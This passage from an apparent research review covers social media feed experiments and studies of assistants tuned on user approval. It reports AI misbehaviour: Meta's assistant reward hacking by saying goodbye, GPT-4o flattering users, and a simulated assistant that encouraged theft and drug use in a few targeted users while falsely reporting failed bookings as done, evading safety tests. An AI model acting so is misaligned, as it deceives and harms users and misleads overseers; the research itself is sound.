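Stray and colleagues' rankers had no detectable effect on wellbeing. How much we can learn from that result depends on how much a feed can affect people's mood. Researchers have tried to measure this by hiding certain posts and by paying people to leave the service.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook made some emotional posts less likely to appear in randomly chosen users' feeds. Some users saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, analysed the posts of 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote more negatively themselves, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positively.

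The effects were tiny, at most about 0.02 standard deviations. People who saw fewer positive posts used roughly one fewer positive word in every thousand. With so many participants, even a difference this small is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak evidence about mood. The researchers concluded that people had come to "experience the same emotions" as their friends, although they had only counted words. Someone who reads that a friend's father has died, for example, may hold back a joke without feeling any sadder.

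The users did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy, which everyone agrees to when opening an account, as informed consent. Many people objected, and PNAS responded with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which acknowledged questions about consent and whether users had a chance to opt out. Academics have since mostly relied on volunteers, which is fairer to users, but volunteers may not be typical. When Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to join the deactivation trial described below, only 19,857, about one in 530, ended up in the main analysis.

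### Paying people to leave

Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, who also led the study of political advertisements, published an earlier deactivation experiment in 2020. They paid Facebook users to stay off the site for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants' wellbeing improved by 0.09 SD. Participants also became less polarized in their political views and knew less about the news. They continued to use Facebook less after the payments stopped, which suggests some of their earlier use was habit.

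Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, report a much larger trial, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, which they ran with Meta as part of the 2020 election study. They paid the control group $25 to stay off the platform for the first week and the treatment group $150 to stay off for all six weeks before the election. Both groups therefore had reason to think they were in a study about leaving, and the trial measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

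After the election, participants reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. An index of the three improved by 0.060 SD among people who stayed off Facebook because they were paid to, and by 0.041 SD among those who stayed off Instagram for the same reason. The intention-to-treat effects, which also count people who kept logging in, work out to about 0.05 and 0.04 SD.

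Averaged over both platforms and all three emotions, the improvement is equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average. The improvement from leaving Facebook was about 22% as large, and from leaving Instagram about 15%.

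The Instagram result is less certain than the Facebook one. In the 2025 working paper, the p-value for Instagram is 0.016 before adjustment but 0.14 after adjustment for the many political outcomes in the same trial, which is above the threshold the researchers set in advance. The Facebook result stays well below that threshold after the same adjustment.

According to the abstract, people over 35 drove the Facebook effect and women under 25 drove the Instagram effect. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, and no other group improved by even half as much. But such a gap can arise by chance, so the more relevant test is whether the effects differ between groups. The p-value for that difference is 0.062 for Instagram and 0.046 for Facebook, where the comparison is between people over 35 and younger users. Allcott and colleagues did not plan either analysis in advance,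 and they also looked at several other ways of dividing the sample. The Instagram finding fits a common worry about young women and is well worth testing again, but it is not yet established.

#### Is an effect this small real?

Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, thinks results like these show very little. In Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025), he says a psychological effect must reach 0.21 SD to be distinguishable from noise, and must be larger still for people to notice it in their lives.

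A fixed threshold is a reasonable rule of thumb for small or non-randomized studies, but it doesn't suit a randomized trial with over 30,000 participants, because chance alone rarely produces a difference of 0.06 SD in a trial that large. Ferguson's doubt that an individual would notice the change is more convincing.

A better reason to be cautious is that an effect this small could come from a small bias. Participants knew whether they were on Facebook, and some of those who stayed away longer may have felt they ought to report an improvement. The treatment group also received $125 more than the control group, which could have cheered some people up slightly. The week that both groups spent off Facebook reduces the first problem but not the second. The trial is good evidence that leaving Facebook for a few weeks does not, on average, make people feel much better or much worse, and somewhat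 weaker evidence that it makes them feel slightly better.

#### What people did instead

Deactivating Facebook cut people's use of it by 37 minutes a day, but their total time on smartphone apps fell by only 9 minutes. About three-quarters of the freed time went to other apps, including Instagram and web browsers. People who deactivated Instagram freed up 20 minutes a day and spent all of it in other apps.

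For Instagram, then, the trial compared one set of apps with another, and any benefit probably came from what those apps contain and not from more time offline. A person who swaps half an hour of Instagram for half an hour of TikTok might feel no different even if both make them miserable. The true effect of doing without social media could therefore be larger than 0.04 SD, or it could run the other way if people depend on these apps for company. (Trials of going without an AI assistant have a similar problem if participants switch to another one.)

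The election setting probably matters less than one might expect. People who were more involved in politics did not benefit significantly more, so there is no sign that a break from campaign news explains the result. The narrow range of countries studied is a bigger limitation. *Deactivation Experiment*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, describes plans for a global trial of reduced social media use, because most existing evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe.

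### The allegations about Meta's own study

Meta also ran its own deactivation study, "Project Mercury", with the survey firm Nielsen around 2020. It became public through a November 2025 court filing by lawyers for US school districts suing Meta and other companies. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), the lawyers quote internal documents in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. They allege that Meta then ended the research, dismissed the results as tainted by negative media coverage, and told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One employee allegedly compared keeping quiet to what tobacco companies had done.

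Meta denies this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its methods were flawed, and that the plaintiffs had cherry-picked quotes. The documents were not public when the filing appeared, and Meta had asked the court to strike them.

Firstpost's *What was Project Mercury that Meta quietly shut down* (2025) reports Stone's more specific objection, that the study only showed that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better after they stopped using it. This would be a strong objection to a study that only followed volunteers who quit, but it is weaker against a randomized trial, because people with such beliefs end up in both groups. Their beliefs might still make leaving feel better than it would for others, so the result might not apply to people who are happy with Facebook. Neither news report gives the study's sample size or effect sizes,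 and neither mentions a control group, so it is hard to tell which kind of study this was.

The allegations add little evidence about whether leaving Facebook improves mood. The trial that Allcott and colleagues ran with Meta found an effect in the same direction, and it had a known design and a contract that prevented Meta from blocking publication. The allegations matter more to whether outsiders can rely on a company to report what it learns about its users' welfare.

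### Hiding toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) removed only rude and abusive content, whereas leaving a platform removes everything on it. In the summer of 2022, they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. A model scored each post and comment by the estimated share of people who would call it toxic. After two weeks of ordinary browsing, the extension hid everything that scored above 0.3 for about half the participants, chosen at random, for six weeks. This removed about 7% of what they would have seen, and the average toxicity of the rest was 73% lower than in the control group.

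| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | −1.3 minutes (−9%) | No clear change | −0.6 minutes (−7%) |
| Advertisements seen per day | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%, borderline) | Not measured |
| Toxicity of participants' own posts | −30% | −25% | No clear change |

Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. As with Instagram's chronological feed, a platform that acted alone would lose some of its users' time to rivals. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, because under a stricter method that accounts for similarities between a person's days, the fall in overall engagement was significant at the 5% level only on Facebook.

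The change in what people wrote is more encouraging. In this study, people's own posts became less toxic once they saw fewer toxic posts, whereas Brady and colleagues' eight weeks of altered Bluesky feeds made no difference to what participants posted. Part of the reason may be that people who don't see an insulting comment can't reply to it with another insult.

The researchers could match only 384 participants to an answer in the final survey, and they found no significant effect on wellbeing. They say the sample was too small to settle whether there was one.

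#### A surprising result on mental health

To settle the question, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues ran a second experiment, reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026). They used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit, in one wave during the 2024 US election campaign and another in the summer of 2025, and measured anxiety and depression with two questionnaires that doctors use for screening. After six weeks, the people whose toxic posts had been hidden were worse off by 0.15 SD. The share with at least moderate symptoms on either questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points.

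Removing posts from a feed might upset people whatever the posts said. To test this, the researchers hid a similar amount of content at random for half of the control group, and this had no effect on their symptoms. Expectations are also unlikely to explain the result, because users with toxic posts hidden were no more likely than others to say their experience had changed.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues favour loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD, as the explanation for the harm. A furious post from a cousin is unpleasant, but the reader also learns from it what the cousin cares about and that the family is arguing again. The harm was larger for people who saw more posts from ordinary acquaintances than from celebrities and organisations. It was close to zero among people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics and seldom know each other. Most of the hidden political posts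 came from the user's own side.

This fits together well, but there are good reasons to wait for a replication. The analysis covers 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although dropout did not differ between groups. The interval around the main estimate runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD, and striking results from modest samples tend to be overestimates. The loneliness questions were added only after the first wave had completed its six-week survey, so fewer people answered them. Stray and colleagues also studied the same three platforms, with a much larger sample, and found no change in wellbeing. However, one of their rankers moved toxic posts down the feed without removing them, and they asked about cheerfulness and calm, not clinical symptoms. Piccardi and colleagues even found that people felt less angry and sad while reading a less hostile feed. A feed could be more pleasant to read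 and still leave people lonelier after six weeks, but no single experiment has shown both.

### Putting a price on leaving

Mood questionnaires cover only part of what people get from a service. Someone may find Facebook mildly depressing but need it to hear about events at their child's school. Economists therefore often ask people for their willingness to accept, which is the smallest payment for which they would give up the service for a set time. Someone who would leave for four weeks for $60 but not for $50 values those weeks at between $50 and $60. This sum can reflect anything the person cares about, including news, friends, habit and fun. If a change to the feed raises it, the person presumably values the service more.

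*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) used this measure in an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users. Roughly one item in eight in their feeds was an advertisement. For one group, an extension hid advertisements, cutting advertising by 82%. For another, it replaced each user's advertisements with ones Facebook had chosen for somebody else.

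Hiding the advertisements increased time on Facebook by only 6%. The researchers cite a nine-year Facebook experiment that found a similarly small effect on time spent. Replacing people's targeted advertisements with ones targeted at other people had a larger long-run effect, reducing active time by 13%. But neither change affected how much people wanted to be paid to leave Facebook for four weeks.

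Perhaps users don't mind advertisements much. The measure may also be too imprecise to detect a modest improvement, since many people have never thought about what a month of Facebook is worth to them and may give quite different answers on different days. Also, the researchers asked the question after six weeks, whereas the 13% fall comes from the longer follow-up. People may have valued Facebook less by that follow-up, but the researchers didn't ask them again.

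Willingness to accept also has the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe with revealed preference. A person who is hooked on a feed may demand a large payment to give it up because the first few days without it would be unpleasant. Another may ask for very little because they would welcome a reason to quit. And a person who leaves while their friends stay loses more than they would if everyone left together, so these payments can't be added up across users to find what a platform is worth to society.

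In the deactivation trials, people wanted money to leave Facebook, then reported feeling slightly better without it. In the 2018 experiment, people who had left also valued Facebook less afterwards, so some of them may have overestimated how much they would miss it. But people can reasonably accept a slightly worse mood in exchange for staying in touch. A designer would want such people to leave if mood were the only measure, but would see no problem with the feed if the only measure were the payment they wanted for leaving.

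### How much should a new ranking affect mood?

If leaving Facebook altogether improves mood by about 0.06 SD, a new ranking would probably have a smaller effect. Stray and colleagues' participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites through the extension, whereas deactivation removed 37 minutes a day of Facebook. If the benefit were proportional to time, removing those eight and a half minutes would improve mood by about 0.014 SD, and reordering the posts would presumably improve it by less. Their interval for wellbeing ran from about −0.04 to +0.03 SD. That range includes an effect of the expected size, so their null result is weak evidence that ranking has no effect on wellbeing, though it is much better evidence against a large effect.

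Changing part of a feed could, however, affect people's mood more than leaving the platform does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Facebook worsens someone's mood by 0.15 SD because they compare their life with other people's, and improves it by 0.10 SD because they feel connected to their friends. Leaving removes both effects, so their mood improves by 0.05 SD. A ranking that hid only the posts that prompt comparison would improve it by 0.15 SD, and one that hid only the posts that make them feel connected would worsen it by 0.10 SD.

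Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest something like this to reconcile their result with the deactivation trials. If they are right, a small effect from leaving is weak evidence of how much a change in ranking could help or harm users. Similarly, a trial that took an assistant away could find almost no effect on mood even if one of the assistant's behaviours did harm and another did good. A developer who removed the behaviour that looked harmful could make users worse off.

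### Time against welfare

These experiments also roughly test whether the time people spend on a service reflects their welfare, which it does in some cases but not others.

| Change | Time or engagement | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook for five more weeks | 37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook | Mood better by 0.060 SD |
| Hiding most advertisements on Facebook | 6% more time | No change in the payment wanted for leaving |
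| Showing more toxic posts in a survey | People 18% more likely to open the comments | Possibly worse for a hateful post, unchanged for a profane one |
| Hiding toxic posts | 9% less time on Facebook (2022 experiment) | Anxiety and depression worse by 0.15 SD (2024–25 experiment) |

In the first row, time fell and welfare rose. The treatment itself was a reduction in time, so the result shows that less use can be better for people, but not that a ranking would produce the same pattern. In the second row, time changed but the welfare measure didn't.

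The survey in the third row, with 4,120 people, comes closest to testing how ranking for engagement could go wrong. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showed people different posts, recorded whether they opened the comments, and then asked what payment they would want for reading more posts like those. People opened the comments more often when the posts were more toxic. There was some evidence that they also wanted a higher payment after a hateful post, which would suggest that they found it unpleasant to read. Swearing alone did not have this effect on payment, and people found posts with swearing more entertaining than clean versions. A system that learned only from clicks would therefore treat hateful posts and posts with swearing alike, though readers seem to dislike only the hateful ones.

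The evidence on hateful posts was suggestive at best, and the researchers seem to have become more cautious about it. In early 2025, the abstract of *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022) included the claim that engagement and welfare "are not necessarily aligned". The version revised in May 2026 keeps the finding that toxic posts attract clicks but no longer mentions welfare.

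In the last row, time and welfare both fall when toxic posts are hidden, which is the opposite of what critics of engagement ranking would predict. A company that kept such posts because they held people's attention might, by luck, have been sparing its users some loneliness. But the time and welfare results come from different people, in different years and on partly different platforms. The 2022 experiment had detailed records of time but few survey answers. The later one had better measures of mental health, but it did not study engagement because it began hiding posts at once, without a baseline period. Nobody has yet measured both time and welfare well in the same people while hiding toxic posts.

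## Does tuning an assistant to please people serve them?

Feed companies mostly have to infer what people want from clicks and time spent. A company that runs an assistant can ask them directly by putting a thumbs-up button under every answer. Asking should help with much of the trouble with engagement, which comes from treating behaviour as approval when it isn't. But people can sincerely approve of an answer that does them no good, and asking them more often won't fix that.

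### From a heart to a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained an assistant on its users' reactions. Users of Meta AI can leave a heart on a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. The team chose hearts because they were plentiful enough at Meta's scale, clearly positive and correlated with retention. New users whose heart rate was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. People who already like an assistant probably both leave hearts and come back, so the correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would make anyone more likely to return.

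The team then trained a smaller model, called a reward model, to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. It plays much the same role as the forecasts in X's ranking formula. During training, the assistant wrote four replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the team adjusted the assistant to make replies like the highest-scoring one more likely. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, learned from paid annotators instead of users. The team kept their weights at 0.7 and 0.3, varied the weight on hearts, and gave each resulting version of the assistant to a random group of users.

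| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score in offline tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The most heavily tuned version sometimes said goodbye in every turn. This is an example of reward hacking, in which training raises the measured quantity without improving what it is meant to represent.

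Both tuned versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The team had chosen the training signal partly for its link to retention, yet training on it led the assistant to close conversations, so approval and engagement can conflict. Han and colleagues list training directly on retention as something to explore, but warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from a single reply.

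### Why agreement can win

Hearts rewarded a tone. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how ratings can also reward agreement with a false belief. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually starts with people comparing two answers to the same prompt. A reward model then gives each answer a score, r, chosen to fit those comparisons:

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r of A − r of B))

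Training makes high-scoring answers more common. In an idealised version, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × r)

where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained assistant agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. If people prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, the gap between the two answers' scores is about 0.41, and each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. Agreement rises to 27% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 5. If people had instead preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, training with β at 5 would have cut agreement to 3%. The numbers are invented, but the formulas are theirs. A slight preference in the ratings can therefore produce a strong tendency in the assistant, either to agree or to correct.

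Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models usually score agreeing replies above or below corrections. They took quiz questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer, and generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the top-scoring reply from larger batches made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

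So these reward models scored true answers above false ones more often than not. But quiz answers are much easier for a rater to check than advice about a marriage. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, because people who hold a misconception will favour the reply that repeats it. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings are riskier than annotators' comparisons, since users always rate replies to their own prompts.

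### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on such ratings. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

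OpenAI's training already combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

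Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to win more thumbs-ups through flattery would look like an improvement. To find out whether training on a signal has gone wrong, a company needs at least one measure that flattery doesn't raise.

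Earlier that week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose between several personalities. In its second account, it also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It reported that stored information about a user could make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

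Neither account separates the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The episode is good evidence that approval ratings can fail to detect sycophancy, but weaker evidence that they caused it.

### When only a few users reward harm

The previous November, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had reported much worse behaviour in a simulation. Language models played the users and rated the replies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. After each round, the researchers trained the assistant on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had gone through.

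Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for recommending theft. So in a further test, only 2% of the simulated users rated harmful encouragement highly. The assistant learned to recognise these users from background details in the conversation, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change, because those tests contained few of the cues that set off the harmful replies.

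The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's test scores, which would have made the model look safer than it was. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better, but in the booking task the assistant then stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of the trip.

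The researchers picked settings where they expected trouble and decided what the simulated users would reward. Their experiment shows what training on ratings can do if a small minority rewards harm, but it can't show how large that minority is.

Evidence from real users has since been milder. When Meta trained its assistant to earn heart reactions, the assistant became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When beliefs were at risk, it was most often because Claude had validated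 something the user already thought.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got thumbs-ups more often than average. People may have liked those conversations for some other reason, such as Claude's help with an urgent problem. But a company that trained on the ratings without further checks would still reward the conversations it has most reason to worry about. These findings don't show that a real product singles out susceptible users the way the simulated one did.

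### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how agreeable advice affects the people who receive it. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's voters had blamed the poster in every case, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of them.

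The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic assistant or one that disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic assistant felt about one point more in the right and were half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, where people imagined being in somebody else's dispute, willingness to repair the relationship was 28% and 21% lower.

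People nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality. They trusted the assistant 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Many described it as objective or fair.

This problem is harder than the one in feeds, because stated preferences can correct some of the errors in engagement data but can themselves be wrong about advice. When Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users which posts they wanted, the answers pointed to a less angry timeline than the one Twitter had built from engagement. Choosing an assistant by how people rated its advice, however, would have favoured the one that made them less willing to apologise.

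The experiments do not show that agreement caused the whole difference. They had no neutral assistant for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Disapproval may therefore have made some participants more contrite than they would otherwise have been. Some participants who discussed real conflicts may also have been right not to apologise. The main results concern what people intended to do after one conversation.

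Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) dealt with two of these limits in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by adding a neutral assistant and following people for three weeks. They assigned 1,364 US adults to an assistant that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

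People with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one, rating them 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. This difference of 0.20 SD is large compared with those in the feed experiments. The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people, but the comparison they were making seems to have changed. The neutral group felt better understood by people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic assistant expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them.

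The satisfaction result needs some caution because Ibrahim and colleagues treated it as exploratory, although they had planned to measure it. They also chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, which gave a sycophantic assistant more chances to do harm. The group with no assistant answered only the first and last surveys, so it can't be used as a comparison for the weekly answers on satisfaction. The neutral assistant may therefore have made people more satisfied with their friends, rather than the sycophantic one making them less satisfied. People felt better straight after talking to the sycophantic assistant than after talking to either of the other assistants, but their emotional wellbeing did not differ between the three assistants.

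Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. OpenAI's plan to offer several personalities would suit the large minority who preferred another style, but would do little for the majority, who would probably pick the flattering one.

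### Liking and wanting

Ratings also depend on when a company collects them. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but people can want something they don't like, as when a smoker craves cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for a milder form of this in people who talked to a friendly assistant (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

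The researchers altered Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations. Adding it made the model behave as if it were seeking a relationship with the user, through humour, claims of emotion, personal disclosures and signs of interest in them, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

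After each conversation, people rated how engaging and likeable the assistant was on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, the warmer, relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher on engagingness than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warmer versions and grown fonder of the colder ones. They did not find the warmer versions more helpful at any stage.

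To measure wanting, the researchers asked people each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended, which is at best a rough measure of craving. People who used the warm versions scored 6 points higher, and the difference grew slightly over the month even as the warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank. They were also about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and some may simply have been sorry that the study was ending.

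The warm versions lifted people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit faded too. After a month, emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was the same in both groups. The interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to +0.05 SD, which just excludes a benefit as large as the 0.06 SD that people gained by leaving Facebook. Social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 SD better with the warm versions. That difference was not statistically significant, though a small benefit remains possible. Giving the assistant access to earlier chats made no difference to emotional or social health.

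Users varied around these averages. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the assistant more while liking it less. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would add one person to that group, though this estimate is quite uncertain.

A company that compared the versions on the first day would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. Collecting ratings after several weeks, in line with OpenAI's promise about long-term satisfaction, would correct much of that error. Measuring retention might not, because people who want an assistant more while enjoying it less may well keep coming back. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a similar problem in feeds, where people can return on impulse rather than because they benefit.

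Training on ratings would not necessarily steer a company away from attachment either. Appeal and attachment both peaked in the moderately warm version, at half the maximum dose, and people found the warmest version off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the unaltered model to that peak. Developers who followed users' ratings would therefore tend to make assistants warmer, up to about the point where people become most attached.

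### Does it matter who pays?

On one view, it is a mistake to expect assistants to repeat the history of feeds. Feeds earn money from advertising, so their owners gain from every extra minute people spend on them, but many people, or their employers, pay for an assistant because it helps them work. A subscriber who gets a good answer in one message pays as much as one who needs ten, and costs less to serve. A programmer will also soon discover if an assistant has praised code that doesn't run.

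The Claude data give this argument some support. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, and fewer than 1% of those carried a moderate or severe risk of distortion. The figure was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for health and wellness. The risk seems lowest in work where users can test an answer themselves.

However, people use the same subscription for help with code and advice about their marriage. OpenAI released its sycophantic update before ChatGPT had any advertising, so a company can make this mistake without advertisers. A company that depends on renewals has less reason to prolong conversations than one that runs a feed, but just as much reason to please its users. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more inclined to return to the assistant that told them they were right.

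The two business models are also becoming harder to separate. Axios reported that Meta, Google and OpenAI were interested in chatbot advertising. Companies already have a reason to please users, and advertising would also give them a reason to prolong conversations, though the reported interest doesn't show that advertising has changed what any assistant tells its users. Paying for an ad-free version might not protect a user from either incentive if subscribers share a model that the company trains on everyone's ratings and visits.

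## What do memory and sustained use do to assistant users?

Someone who talks to the same assistant every day for months may become attached to it because it remembers them, because talking to it has become a habit, or because it is warm and agreeable. In ordinary use these causes occur together, so a company can't easily tell which one made its users attached. The experiments on sycophancy and warmth changed the assistant's manner. To test memory, researchers have to keep the assistant's manner and the number of conversations the same and change only the information it has about the user.

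### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closest to doing this. Their 992 participants discussed relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day with an assistant that had a memory of earlier conversations, a profile based on an intake survey, or neither. The topics ran from the foundations of a healthy relationship on the first day to planning a difficult conversation on the fifth. All three groups filled in the survey, so filling it in can't explain any difference between them. Participants rated both personalised versions as considerably more tailored to them than the version without personalisation.

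Memory did not make users feel closer to the assistant. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day in all three groups, or 0.6 points over the week, and the groups' averages differed by less than 0.1 points. The 95% interval for memory's effect runs from roughly −0.23 to +0.28 points, which excludes an effect half as large as the week's rise.

A slow effect is harder to rule out. Memory can't make a difference on the first day and can make little on the second, so its effect should show up as faster growth in closeness. The estimate is an extra 0.03 points a day, with an interval from about −0.03 to +0.09. At the top of that range, closeness would grow 60% faster with memory than without it, and five days of data are too few to exclude that.

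The other comparisons are more mixed. Asterisks mark differences from the group without personalisation that are significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey profile |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible suggestions accepted | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | +0.48* | +0.28 |
| Count of personal disclosures | +0.30 (borderline) | No clear difference |
| Comfort asking an expert for advice | No clear difference | +0.30* |
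| Willingness to act on the assistant's advice, first day | −0.34* | −0.39* |
| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | −0.22* | −0.15* |

The first two rows come from a test of over-reliance. Participants listed unusual uses for a household object, believing that their bonus partly depended on giving plausible answers. Some of the assistant's suggestions were impossible. Personalisation did not lead people to accept more of these, though the memory group did accept more of the plausible suggestions, which seems reasonable. This result may not extend to personal advice, because people who can spot a bad use for a household object may still defer too readily to an assistant about their marriage.

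People in all three groups said their conversations grew deeper over the week, and to about the same extent. But the number of personal details in their messages grew about 60% faster in the memory group. This analysis was exploratory, so it only suggests that people may tell an assistant with memory more than they realise.

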